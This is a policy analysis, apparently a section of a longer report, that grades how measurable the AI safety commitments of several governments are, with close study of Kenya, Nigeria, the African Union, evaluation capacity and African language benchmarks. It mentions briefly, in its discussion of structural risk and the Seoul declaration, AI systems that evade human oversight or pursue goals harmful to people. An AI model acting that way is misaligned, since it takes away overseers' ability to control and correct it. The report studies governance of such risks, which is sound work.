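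Singapore's strategy of December 2023 sets a goal of 15,000 AI practitioners but no numerical goal for safety. The government already supports AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their AI systems, so it could have promised to put a certain number of the systems used in public services through such tests by a certain year.

Israel launched its national programme on 9 August 2026. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Prime Minister Netanyahu gave it the goals of making the country a "global superpower" in AI and promoting its economic success. The initiatives that Globes describes in *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* include 30 hours of AI lessons a year for pupils in two school grades, the return of 100 scientists from abroad, and the purchase of up to 100,000 Nvidia processors. The first two are countable, and Globes reports that three scientists have already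 committed to return. The processor figure is only a maximum, and none of these initiatives concerns safety.

The Israel Innovation Authority's 2026 AI strategy similarly focuses on how the country's high-tech sector can stay among the leaders. It calls for government action on regulation, infrastructure and skills to support that aim. The European auditors found that Israel often assigns AI tasks to ministries through government resolutions, so its safety commitments may be in those resolutions instead.

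### Which kinds of promise can outsiders check?

The table groups the main commitments by what the government promised. "Answered" lists the checklist questions for which the text or an official announcement gives a usable answer.

| Kind of promise | Commitment | Answered | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New institution | Australia: open an AI Safety Institute in early 2026 | Action, body, deadline, public evidence, money | None for this grade | Delivery |
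| New institution | South Korea: open a centre for sharing AI threat information by the end of 2026 | Action, body, deadline, public evidence | None for this grade | Delivery |
| Test facility | South Korea: build a red-teaming testbed by June 2027 | Action, body, deadline | Public evidence uncertain | Delivery, if its opening is public |
| Spending | South Korea: about 3 percent of research budget for security technology by the end of 2030 | Action, body, deadline, indicator, target, public evidence | Baseline | Delivery |
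| Spending | Brazil: about 103 million reais for regulation and governance by 2028 | Action, deadline, public evidence, money | None for this grade | Delivery |
| Spending | Canada: 50 million dollars for the AI Safety Institute | Body, money | Deadline, defined result | Aspiration |
| Staff | Japan: expand the AI Safety Institute | Body, indicator, baseline | Target, deadline | Aspiration |
| Law | Canada: introduce online safety laws | Action, public evidence | Deadline | Aspiration |
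| Incident reporting | India: set up a national incident system | Action | Deadline | Aspiration |
| System performance | Canada: government AI works equally well in English and French | Result, target | Indicator, baseline, deadline | Aspiration |

The delivery commitments are promises to open something or to spend a stated sum by a stated year. A promise to expand an existing body is harder to measure, because growth has no natural end point and the government has to choose one. Only one promise in the table, the Canadian sentence on languages, concerns how AI systems will behave, and none of the table's commitments qualifies as an outcome commitment.

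Several grades depend on my reading of a few words.

A stricter reader might reject "early 2026" as a deadline, or treat Brazil's figure as a non-binding budget estimate. India's incident system would probably do more for safety than a Korean spending target, though it scores lower.

### Do laws, capacity or the international network explain the differences?

Among these countries, an AI law seems neither necessary for a dated commitment nor enough to produce one. Australia has no general AI law but gave its safety institute an opening date. Japan's plan rests on a statute, but its safety actions have no deadlines. South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a master plan, a national committee and a safety institute, according to the OECD, but the country set up its safety institute in November 2024, before the Act took effect.

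Membership of the international network of safety institutes explains even less. The network has ten participants, according to the Japanese slide, and its founding members include Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The safety commitments of these five range from the most precise in this group to some of the vaguest. Membership may encourage a government to have an institute, but it does not oblige the government to publish a target for it.

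Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for the lack of measurable commitments. An institute with 31 people, some of them part-time, has good reason not to promise a hundred model evaluations a year. But a shortage of testers cannot explain why Japan set no date for its rules on AI agents, because ministries will write those rules. Limited capacity also doesn't fit Canada, which has three national AI institutes and a statistics agency that already surveys businesses about AI.

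Two simpler explanations fit at least as well. South Korea's plan is a list of instructions to ministries and uses the same format for data centres as for security, so its precision may reflect a drafting habit more than a special concern for safety. Australia had no institute when it wrote its plan, so setting one up was an obvious step to put a date on.

Eight selected countries, with one or a few commitments each, cannot prove any of these explanations. A proper test would need many more strategies, and coders who graded the commitments without knowing which countries had a law or an institute.

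Comparisons within a single document are more informative, because the law, the officials and the network membership are the same throughout. Canada gave years for jobs and business adoption but not for any of its ten safety actions. South Korea gave a baseline for its share of the chip market but not for its spending on security technology. National differences cannot explain these gaps. They probably arose because statistics on jobs, adoption and market share already existed when officials wrote the strategies, while hardly anyone had been counting harm from AI.

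## What do African strategies promise on safety and oversight?

One indicator in Kenya's AI strategy is the number of reported incidents in which an AI system behaved harmfully. None of the strategies in the last two sections has this indicator. The government wants the number to fall, but the strategy's tables give no baseline or target, so outsiders cannot yet check the promise. Most other African safety commitments are promises to set up a body or write a framework, and few have their own deadline.

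### Who has a strategy, and since when

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026, 13 of them in 2023 or later.

| Year of adoption | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Mauritius |
| 2020 | Egypt |
| 2022 | Rwanda, Tunisia |
| 2023 | Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe |
| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria |

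The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, so fewer than one in three has a strategy. The list is only a rough guide. Zimbabwe appears under both 2023 and 2026, and Lesotho appears both as having a strategy and as still developing one, along with South Africa, Togo and Uganda. Morocco is missing, although it has a roadmap called Morocco AI 2030.

Trackers disagree on the dates and status of some strategies. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a nine-country comparison for the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert, treats Algeria's 2024 strategy as a draft. It also lists a Ghanaian strategy that runs from 2025 to 2035, which is very unlikely to be the one the OECD dates to 2023. Evaluators have to establish which document is in force before they look for deadlines in it.

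### The African Union's continental strategy

The African Union (AU) Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy has 15 action areas, including agriculture and technical standards for safe and secure AI. It does not bind member states, which have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy, so the AU can make firm promises only about its own conduct. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, call the strategy a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules.

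The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 in two phases with a gap between them:

- **2025 to 2026**: governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training and the first centres of excellence.
- **2027**: a midterm review.
- **From 2028**: the core projects, adjusted in light of the review.

Three of the AU's safety commitments are specific enough to check. The AU Commission is to host an annual conference on AI safety and security and to set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The AU is also to designate a centre of excellence that will analyse risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.

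The timetable puts the commitment to designate centres that study safety in the first phase, so the AU has until the end of 2026 to meet it. It may well miss that deadline. In April 2026, according to Buza and Taha, the AU's Peace and Security Council was still suggesting an African Centre of Excellence on AI, though the council may have meant a different centre.

The monitoring chapter is much weaker. The AU plans a web dashboard, an African AI readiness index and the 2027 review, which is partly meant to "refine indicators", but the safety chapter has no indicators. The dashboard is supposed to show progress in "mitigating all its risks", which nobody could measure without a list of the risks and a definition of mitigation. A readiness index would be easier to compile, but it measures what a country is equipped to do, so a country could rise in it by passing laws and training engineers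 even while AI-enabled fraud was spreading.

### Kenya's indicators

Kenya's government launched its strategy in March 2025. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) sets out seven themes, each with a table of objectives, flagship projects, intended results and key performance indicators. Six of the projects deal directly with safety or oversight:

- write local ethical and safety standards for AI
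- apply the standards through conformity assessments, safety audits and technical regulations
- set up a national AI risk and safety institute
- make an ethical impact assessment mandatory for AI in the public sector
- update the guidelines for buying and using AI in the public sector
- create a complaints and redress mechanism, possibly through the ombudsman

This set of tools is more complete than Canada's ten safety actions because it covers both checks before a system goes into use and complaints afterwards, but the indicators are less impressive.

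| Intended result | Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent policy framework | Number of policies implemented | Output |
| Better risk and safety standards | Number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted | Output |
| Laws that keep up with AI | Number of laws reviewed and enacted | Output |
| Coordination across borders | Number of partnerships | Output |
| Public support for AI policies | Number of government programmes that seek it | Output |
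| Stronger information security | 100 percent pass rate on cybersecurity audits, and threats resolved | Partly outcome |
| Safer and more inclusive AI | Fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI behaviour | Outcome |

The first five rows list all the governance indicators. Each counts something the government produces, so ten weak safety standards would score better than one good one. No indicator covers the safety institute or the audits, so the government could report success on standards even if the institute never opened and nobody audited any systems. The public would learn far more from the number of audits and the share of systems that failed them.

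The incident indicator measures what people care about, but it conflicts with the complaints mechanism under the same objective. As with Japan's planned advice services, making it easier to complain would raise the count even if AI systems had become safer. A ministry could keep the count low by not advertising the mechanism. The government could avoid this by letting the mechanism run for a year, using that year's total as the baseline, and then reporting incidents by severity and per system in use.

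The strategy's examples of incidents are also narrow. It mentions data breaches and privacy violations, so officials would have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice counts.

Kenya's targets for economic projects are firmer than its safety target. They include three data centres built to a named technical standard within five years, at least 1,000 potential investors trained and at least 50 successful startups publicised. The only numerical safety target is a 100 percent pass rate on audits. This is demanding, but the table doesn't specify who carries out the audits or what a system must do to pass.

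### Kenya's plan for carrying it out

The strategy's tables have no columns for a responsible body, a deadline, a baseline or a target. Such details normally go in an implementation plan. CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* describes a phased approach that starts with policy, infrastructure and training, followed by milestones and a monitoring and evaluation framework. The strategy's legal expert came from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, so CIPIT's account is well informed but not independent.

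The government released a roadmap on 31 December 2025, nine months after the launch. It is unclear whether the roadmap has been adopted. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* lists it as under deliberation, but Buza and Taha, writing for the same service seven months later, describe it as adopted. If the roadmap gives each safety project a ministry and a year, it will supply most of what the tables lack.

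It is also unclear whether Kenya has budgeted the money for its strategy. The strategy requires 152 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, but this is a cost estimate. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, write that the government has "committed" this sum, about 1.1 billion US dollars, mainly for infrastructure. Neither source gives the share for safety.

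The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, gives Kenya some credit for time-bound goals, such as AI hubs in special economic zones. But it regrets that Kenya did not define a role for itself in international safety research or call for an African AI safety institute. The national institute that Kenya promises would partly address this, though the strategy doesn't describe what the institute would study.

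### Nigeria's risk framework

Nigeria's strategy covers 2025 to 2029. The communications ministry published a draft in August 2024 and the final text in September 2025. Accounts of the strategy use "risk framework" to mean two different things, only one of which is a commitment.

Nigeria's draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, by the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, has a chapter of about eight pages on risks and how to mitigate them, which is more than most strategies give the subject. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, single out Nigeria for its formal risk assessment framework with explicit categories of risk.

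The strategy draws on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency. That framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

1. **Govern**: assign responsibility for AI risks and set the rules.
2. **Map**: establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
3. **Measure**: test the system and track the risks with suitable metrics.
4. **Manage**: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

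Listing categories of risk mostly belongs to the mapping function of the American model. A government that went on to the third function, measurement, would have to choose indicators, which most of the strategies in this report do not do.

Nigeria has yet to build the second framework. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* lists the strategy's main governance proposals: national AI principles, a regulatory body, published guidelines for responsible development, and a "comprehensive risk management framework". The government would keep this last promise by publishing the framework, even if no ministry used it.

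Digital Watch's *Nigirian National AI Strategy (NAIS) 2024* describes a roadmap with timelines, performance indicators and responsible bodies. But according to the draft's contents page, the implementation plan is only one page long, so most of that detail would have to be in the chapter on the strategy's pillars.

As in Kenya, the best-known numbers concern matters other than safety and oversight. The government aims to give 70 percent of the youth workforce basic AI skills. In March 2025, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the ministry's policies, adopted an 18-month plan to halve document processing time and have 80 percent of its staff using AI tools. The plan ended in September 2026, so NITDA should now be able to publish the results.

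NITDA could also supply a safety indicator with little extra work. Since February 2025, federal institutions have needed its approval to buy any AI-enabled system worth 10 million naira or more, which is only several thousand US dollars. The agency should therefore have a fairly full list of the federal government's new AI systems, which half of the governments in the European audit lacked. Nigeria could use the list to support a commitment such as "By the end of 2027, NITDA will publish a risk assessment for every AI system it clears." Anyone could then work out the share completed, because the list provides the total number of systems.

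Nigeria's most testable AI safety rule is outside its national AI strategy. From March 2028, the central bank will require financial institutions to run automated anti-money-laundering systems. Any AI models in those systems must pass an independent validation every year, covering accuracy, fairness, bias and performance drift. If the central bank published the number of models that failed, Nigeria would have a safety statistic for one industry.

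### A twelve-point rubric for 20 countries

Onunwa and Shehu are the main source on monitoring in the other countries. They scored 20 African countries in October 2025 for Column Content, a content consultancy. Their report is a useful survey but not academic research. Two of its source links for Egypt contain a ChatGPT tracking tag, so they apparently found some of the evidence with a chatbot.

The rubric has 12 criteria in four groups, for a total of 24 points:

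| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Policy design | Finished strategy, level of detail, institutional home |
| Implementation | Budget, participation, projects under way |
| Governance and accountability | Legal framework, ethics, monitoring |
| External engagement | Regional work, international work, foreign AI investment |

Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest with 20 points each, followed by Kenya and Mauritius with 19. More than half of the 20 countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring. Most strategies had no indicators or reporting systems to track progress.

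The two leading countries differ greatly on monitoring. Egypt has performance indicators tied to milestones after one, three and five years. Ethiopia's policy has no clear indicators or reporting system, though the country's AI institute reports directly to the prime minister and received 1.13 billion birr in the 2025 budget, 42 percent more than the year before. Their equal totals don't show this difference because monitoring is only one of 12 criteria. Another is foreign investment, for which the evidence in Ethiopia includes a planned bitcoin mine. If the criteria have equal weight, as the total of 24 suggests, a country can make up for having no monitoring by attracting a data centre.

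A government could score 18 points, only two behind the leaders, without earning any for law, ethics or monitoring. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can check a country's safety commitments. The individual entries are much more useful because they show which countries have indicators and which have only a budget.

### Nine commitments graded

The table applies the eight questions to the most definite safety commitments of the AU, Kenya and Nigeria, and to one from Zambia. An asterisk means the commitment has no date of its own, so the deadline is the last year of the strategy. A dash means the question does not matter for a delivery commitment.

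| Commitment | Action | Body | Deadline | Indicator | Baseline | Target | Public evidence | Money or staff | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU: designate a centre of excellence on AI safety | Yes | Yes | 2026 | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |
| AU: hold an annual conference on AI safety | Yes | Yes | Yearly | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |
| Kenya: set up an AI risk and safety institute | Yes | Unclear | 2030* | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |
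| Kenya: make ethical impact assessments mandatory in the public sector | Yes | Unclear | 2030* | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |
| Kenya: reduce reported AI incidents | Yes | Unclear | 2030* | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Aspiration |
| Kenya: pass all cybersecurity audits | Partly | Unclear | 2030* | Yes | No | 100 percent | Unclear | Unclear | Aspiration |
| Nigeria: create a risk management framework | Yes | Partly | 2029* | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |
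| Nigeria: set up an expert group on AI ethics | Yes | Partly | 2029* | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |
| Zambia: extend the telecoms regulator's remit to AI | Yes | Yes | 2026* | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |

Seven delivery commitments out of nine looks better than the richer countries' record, but only the AU's two would remain if the count excluded the asterisked commitments, which have no dates of their own. Late deadlines also weaken accountability. Kenya and Nigeria both hold general elections in 2027, two or three years before anyone could fairly say that their governments had broken these promises.

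Zambia's deadline is much closer. Its strategy runs from 2024 to 2026, with goals for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. The Global Center on AI Governance considers this timetable too ambitious for a country that still has to fix its power supply and internet access. That is a fair criticism of the infrastructure goals, but giving an existing regulator responsibility for AI is a legal change that doesn't depend on new infrastructure.

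Kenya's incident indicator would be far more valuable than Nigeria's expert group, but it gets a lower grade. With a published baseline, a 2030 target and annual counts, the indicator would come close to a full outcome commitment.

### How prominent safety is

Iluobe and Selvan compared how much attention African governments pay to safety and to development. They read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. All 14 strategy documents got the top rating for emphasis on development, but the ratings for safety varied widely.

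| Prominence of safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Leaders tended to emphasize safety less in their statements than their countries did in their strategies. Ethiopia's emphasis was medium-high in its policy but low in its leaders' statements, and Nigeria's was high and medium, respectively. Morocco's was high in both. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to include aspirations that governments can't carry out in the near term. The statements may be a better guide to what leaders care about.

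The ratings do not show which commitments can be checked. Zambia and Egypt are both in the lowest group, although Zambia named a regulator and a short timetable, and Egypt has dated milestones for its strategy as a whole. The study's "framework depth" rating could have helped, since it covers implementation mechanisms, monitoring and enforcement, but it barely distinguishes the documents. Thirteen of the 14 were rated "substantive" and the other, Mauritania's, "moderate". Ethiopia's policy, which has no clear indicators, received the same rating as Egypt's strategy.

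The study also has smaller weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan report no measure of agreement between coders, though Azin and Zandhessami reported one for their own sample. They give the number of countries as 12 in the introduction and 13 in the method section. They group Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption and call Nigeria intermediate, but these labels fit the ratings of the two countries' speeches, not their strategies. The broad pattern probably still holds, since no plausible recoding would make safety as prominent as development.

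### Near-term harms and the longer view

Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns slower and larger dangers, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They find that African governments write overwhelmingly about proximate safety, and conclude that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all" in existing strategies.

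That conclusion goes too far. The African Union asks its Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It also discusses autonomous weapons and the danger that AI systems could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting one. Several entries in the Government of Kenya's list of challenges concern dependence on foreign data centres, chips and AI systems, which is a structural risk by Iluobe and Selvan's own definition. Nigeria signed the declaration of the 2024 Seoul summit, whose signatories committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight.

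The passages on risk in African strategies mostly describe dangers or call for discussion, and few lead to a commitment with a date. Kenya's definite response to the structural risk of dependence is to promise data centres and chip production, which is also industrial policy. Nigeria was one of 28 signatories that jointly promised thresholds in Seoul, so no single government can be blamed if they never appear.

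### Should development come first?

A government that cannot provide reliable electricity has good reasons to make AI safety a low priority. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu as saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while electricity is so scarce. On this view, AI safety can wait until countries are richer. Clinics, schools and power lines bring large and certain benefits, whereas many AI risks are uncertain and the most dangerous systems are built elsewhere. Working on a risk framework also leaves officials less time for projects such as a vaccination register.

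Iluobe and Selvan reply first that many of the harms have already occurred. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also argue that the conflict between safety and opportunity is partly political, because large technology companies influence which problems governments consider urgent. Finally, they warn that early choices of infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse.

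The first reply is the strongest, but it shows only that the harms exist. A finance ministry would need to know how large they are to decide whether money does more good in an AI safety institute than in a clinic. Iluobe and Selvan give no estimate, which is another reason to want Kenya's incident count.

More than 20 of the 151 contributors listed in Nigeria's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (NITDA, 2025) worked for Amazon, Google, Huawei, Meta or Microsoft, which gives some support to the point about companies. Yet the strategy is one of the two that Iluobe and Selvan rate highest on safety, so the companies' presence evidently did not keep safety out of it.

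Even if development comes first, that is a reason to make fewer safety promises rather than vague ones. A poor country could reasonably make only two, each with a deadline and a responsible ministry, and adding those details would cost nothing extra.

Safety and development also overlap more than the argument assumes. One project under consideration in Kenya is a chatbot that would give advice on pregnancy and childbirth in local dialects. If it gives dangerous advice in one of them, it fails both as a health project and as a safe AI system. Midwives could check a sample of its answers in each dialect. The error rate, published before launch and every year afterwards, would be an indicator of both development and safety.

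## Can African governments carry out and check what they promise?

Even if Kenya's government added a baseline, a target and a date to its promise to reduce AI incidents, it could still lack the staff to investigate them, or have the staff and publish nothing. For African countries, most of the evidence on what governments can do and what outsiders can verify comes from an international index and a study of who runs AI tests.

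### What the Global Index on Responsible AI counts

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares how governments protect people from harm by AI, using human rights as the yardstick. The Global Center on AI Governance produces it. For the 2024 edition, researchers looked for evidence from 138 countries on 19 subjects, under three pillars:

- **Government frameworks**: laws, policies, strategies and guidelines.
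- **Government actions**: steps to put policies into practice, though draft policies also counted here.
- **Non-state actors**: work by civil society, universities and companies.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for the latest edition. A researcher in each country completes a survey and must cite a public source for every coding decision. A coordinator or regional supervisor looks for omissions, another reviewer checks the coding, and a central team compares countries for consistency. Governments have no say in whether the index covers them.

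The researchers count only public sources, so they cannot distinguish a ministry that did nothing from one that published nothing. This makes it much harder to judge what a government is able to do, but it hardly affects whether they can tell if outsiders can check a promise, since the public has the same sources.

### Eleven countries out of 41

The 2024 edition included "safety, accuracy and reliability" among its 19 subjects. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 41 African countries assessed, or 27 percent, showed activity on this subject under at least one pillar. Only Kenya showed activity under all three. Africa's average score on the subject was the lowest of any region.

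The standard for "activity" was low. The evidence for Kenya includes a passage in its digital masterplan on the need for a future AI plan to ensure safety. The evidence for Ghana is that the government was working on a policy framework. Neither involves testing or inspecting an AI system, so the figure of 11 is weak evidence of how many countries could do either. The figure is also old, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence in November 2023, before Kenya and Nigeria had strategies.

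The world as a whole may not have done much better than Africa. ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, reports that 38 countries, or 28 percent of those assessed, had taken steps on the same subject. The 28 percent may count only steps by governments. If so, it is not comparable with Africa's 27 percent.

### The 2026 edition

The index's second edition came out in July 2026 and covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, with evidence up to September 2025. Its three pillars are now AI policy, engagement by civil society, and enabling conditions such as the rule of law, so it cannot show whether Kenya is still alone under all three of the old ones. "Safety and security" has also replaced the old safety subject. Adeleke and colleagues therefore compare only simpler facts across editions, such as whether a framework exists, and not total scores.

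The new edition is more useful for studying commitments because researchers now record whether a framework has an implementing body, an implementation plan, a budget estimate and monitoring arrangements.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives Africa an average score of 22 out of 100, against 35 worldwide. It found 170 cases in which an African framework covered one of the index's policy topics. That is about a quarter of the 663 possible across 17 topics and 39 countries. Only 21 percent of the 170 cases, or about 36, were legally enforceable.

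African governments were much better at carrying out policies on labour and skills than on ethics and sustainability, a heading that includes fairness, transparency and human oversight. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 66 percent of the skills cases (19 of 29) and 20 percent of the ethics cases (9 of 44). With so few cases, a few new programmes could change these percentages noticeably. The difference is still plausible, because a ministry can start a training course with an existing college and announce it online, whereas overseeing other ministries' AI systems takes specialists and the authority to demand answers. The index also counts whether a programme exists, not whether it works, which favours training courses.

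Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria have recently adopted new measures on AI safety, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). Morocco was already among the earlier 11 countries, so adding these five to that total would count it twice.

Two forewords to the report by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), *Global Index on Responsible AI*, explain the gap between policy and practice differently. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme mainly blames a lack of means, such as money, infrastructure and technical staff, but also mentions bargaining power. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, thinks bargaining power is the main problem, because governments have to regulate technologies they depend on and cannot replace. These problems need different remedies, since more money would help with a shortage of staff but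 would not oblige a developer to let a government test its model.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It identifies who held design authority and who held infrastructure authority in each project. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm, and how to score and analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Three researchers coded every project from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

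| Control over the project | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| Africans led the design, outsiders controlled the infrastructure | 3 | Partial |
| Africans led the design and partly controlled the infrastructure | 1 | Partial |
| Africans controlled both | 2 | High |
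| Africans led a review that ran no models | 2 | Limited to their own analysis |

Across the twelve projects studied, African teams that led the design had at most partial independence unless they also controlled the infrastructure. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The projects were also chosen for their public documentation, so they are not a representative sample.

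Two of the projects needed surprisingly little computing power. Sunbird AI's project in Uganda, one of the two highly independent ones, used only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. In another, a Spanish team tested an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries using a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of hardware cannot explain why the African hospitals supplied images but had no part in the analysis. These were small, specialised models, however, and a government that wanted to test an advanced chatbot for dangerous abilities would need far more computing power. Segun and colleagues stress that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard to test the most advanced models.

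### Kenya in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, of which Kenya is the only African member. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents.

In the February exercise, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Their role grew in July, when they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leaders contributed new tasks. The work on Kenya's tasks was divided as follows:

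| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Write the tasks and the tools for them | Kenya |
| Translate the test data into Kiswahili and judge the answers | Kenya |
| Run the models | Singapore |
| Write the guides for judging answers | Singapore |
| Lead the overall analysis | Singapore |

Kenya therefore had some design authority but no documented infrastructure authority. Nothing in the public record suggests that it had the right to reuse the tools, or that it could have repeated the test if a developer had released a new version of one of the models the next month. The reports may leave out some of what participants did, and Kenya may have preferred this division of labour. Still, a Kenyan minister could truthfully say that the country "takes part in international AI safety testing" even if Kenya could not test a system itself.

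The index's total scores do not reflect this difference. Nigeria scores 45.9 and Singapore 45.2, although Singapore ran models in all three joint tests. Like the totals in the 20-country rubric, the index's totals combine too many subjects to show whether a government can examine an AI system.

### Does Kenya have an AI safety institute?

Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues refer to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" and say it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Adan and Wiaterek co-wrote both papers, so the earlier statement is unlikely to have been an oversight.

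Timing explains only part of the difference. The 2025 paper cites material from June of that year, after Kenyan staff had worked on the February exercise. The rest probably comes from different definitions. Segun and colleagues were looking for a dedicated research and policy centre, and they note separately that Kenya's special envoy for technology represented the country in the network. Adan and colleagues call all ten members "institutes", including the European Union's AI Office. Kenya most likely joined the network before it had a separate institute and acquired a standing team later, though neither paper dates the change.

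Kenya's promise to set up an AI risk and safety institute is harder to check than its grade of delivery commitment suggests, because the government could say the existing team fulfils it, while a critic could reply that the strategy meant something larger. A published founding order, staff list and budget would settle the dispute.

### Which languages are ready for testing

A safety test in English may miss faults that appear in Hausa or Zulu. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines which African languages are suitable for AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It considers how much text in each language is online, how well models perform in it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where it is spoken has an AI policy.

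| Readiness | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu, Amharic |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Kikuyu, Luo |
| In need of foundational support | The rest, out of more than 2,000 | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Ready" means that researchers could build a useful test in the language, not that AI systems are safe in it. Swahili is in the top group, "fully ready", but in the July 2025 joint test, automated scoring disagreed with human judges most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A government testing a chatbot in a "fully ready" language would still have to pay people to read the answers.

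The policy criterion is also questionable, because having a strategy does not in itself make a language easier to test. Azime and colleagues treat Kenya as still drafting its policy, although the government launched its strategy in March 2025. This classification may have counted against Kikuyu and Luo.

Segun and colleagues propose benchmarks for at least 25 African languages, the same number that Azime and colleagues place in the top two groups of their ranking. Benchmarks for those 25 would still leave out Venda and Ndebele, both official languages of South Africa, which are not among the 58 languages ranked above the lowest group.

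### Budgets, donors and monitoring

Kenya and Senegal have put figures on their AI plans, but Onunwa and Shehu found public monitoring weak in both. The two parliaments would need a separate budget line for safety and a report at the end of each year to find out what their governments spend on it.

Foreign donors pay for much of the independent checking. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign Office are the main funders of the 2026 index. They also fund a new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Global Center on AI Governance is setting up with the University of Cape Town, according to the centre's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). A cut by either donor could weaken both projects. The American aid agency USAID, which has since closed, helped fund the index's first edition, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls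 for better human rights protections*. The index also ranks Canada and Britain, which is a reason for the centre to keep publishing its country data.

Some African governments have their own evaluation systems. South Africa has a Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation, and its cabinet adopted a national evaluation policy in 2011. Yet Onunwa and Shehu rate the country's monitoring of AI policy as weak. South Africa had only a draft AI policy at the time, so the department had no adopted strategy to monitor. Once the country adopts one, the department could track the strategy's safety commitments alongside other government programmes, which would be cheaper than building a separate system for AI.

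### What testing before public use would take

Suppose a government promises that from 2028 it will test every AI system before the public uses it. Assume that ministries introduce ten such systems a year, each in five African languages. The February 2025 joint test used over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, or roughly 600 per language. At that rate, each system would need about 3,000 prompts.

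| Work | Calculation for ten systems | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the prompts | 30,000 prompts at 5 minutes each | 2,500 |
| Judge the answers | 30,000 answers, two readers, 3 minutes each | 3,000 |
| Set up and analyse the tests | 240 hours per system | 2,400 |
| Repeat each test once after an update | Judging again, plus half the technical work | 4,200 |
| Total | | 12,100 |

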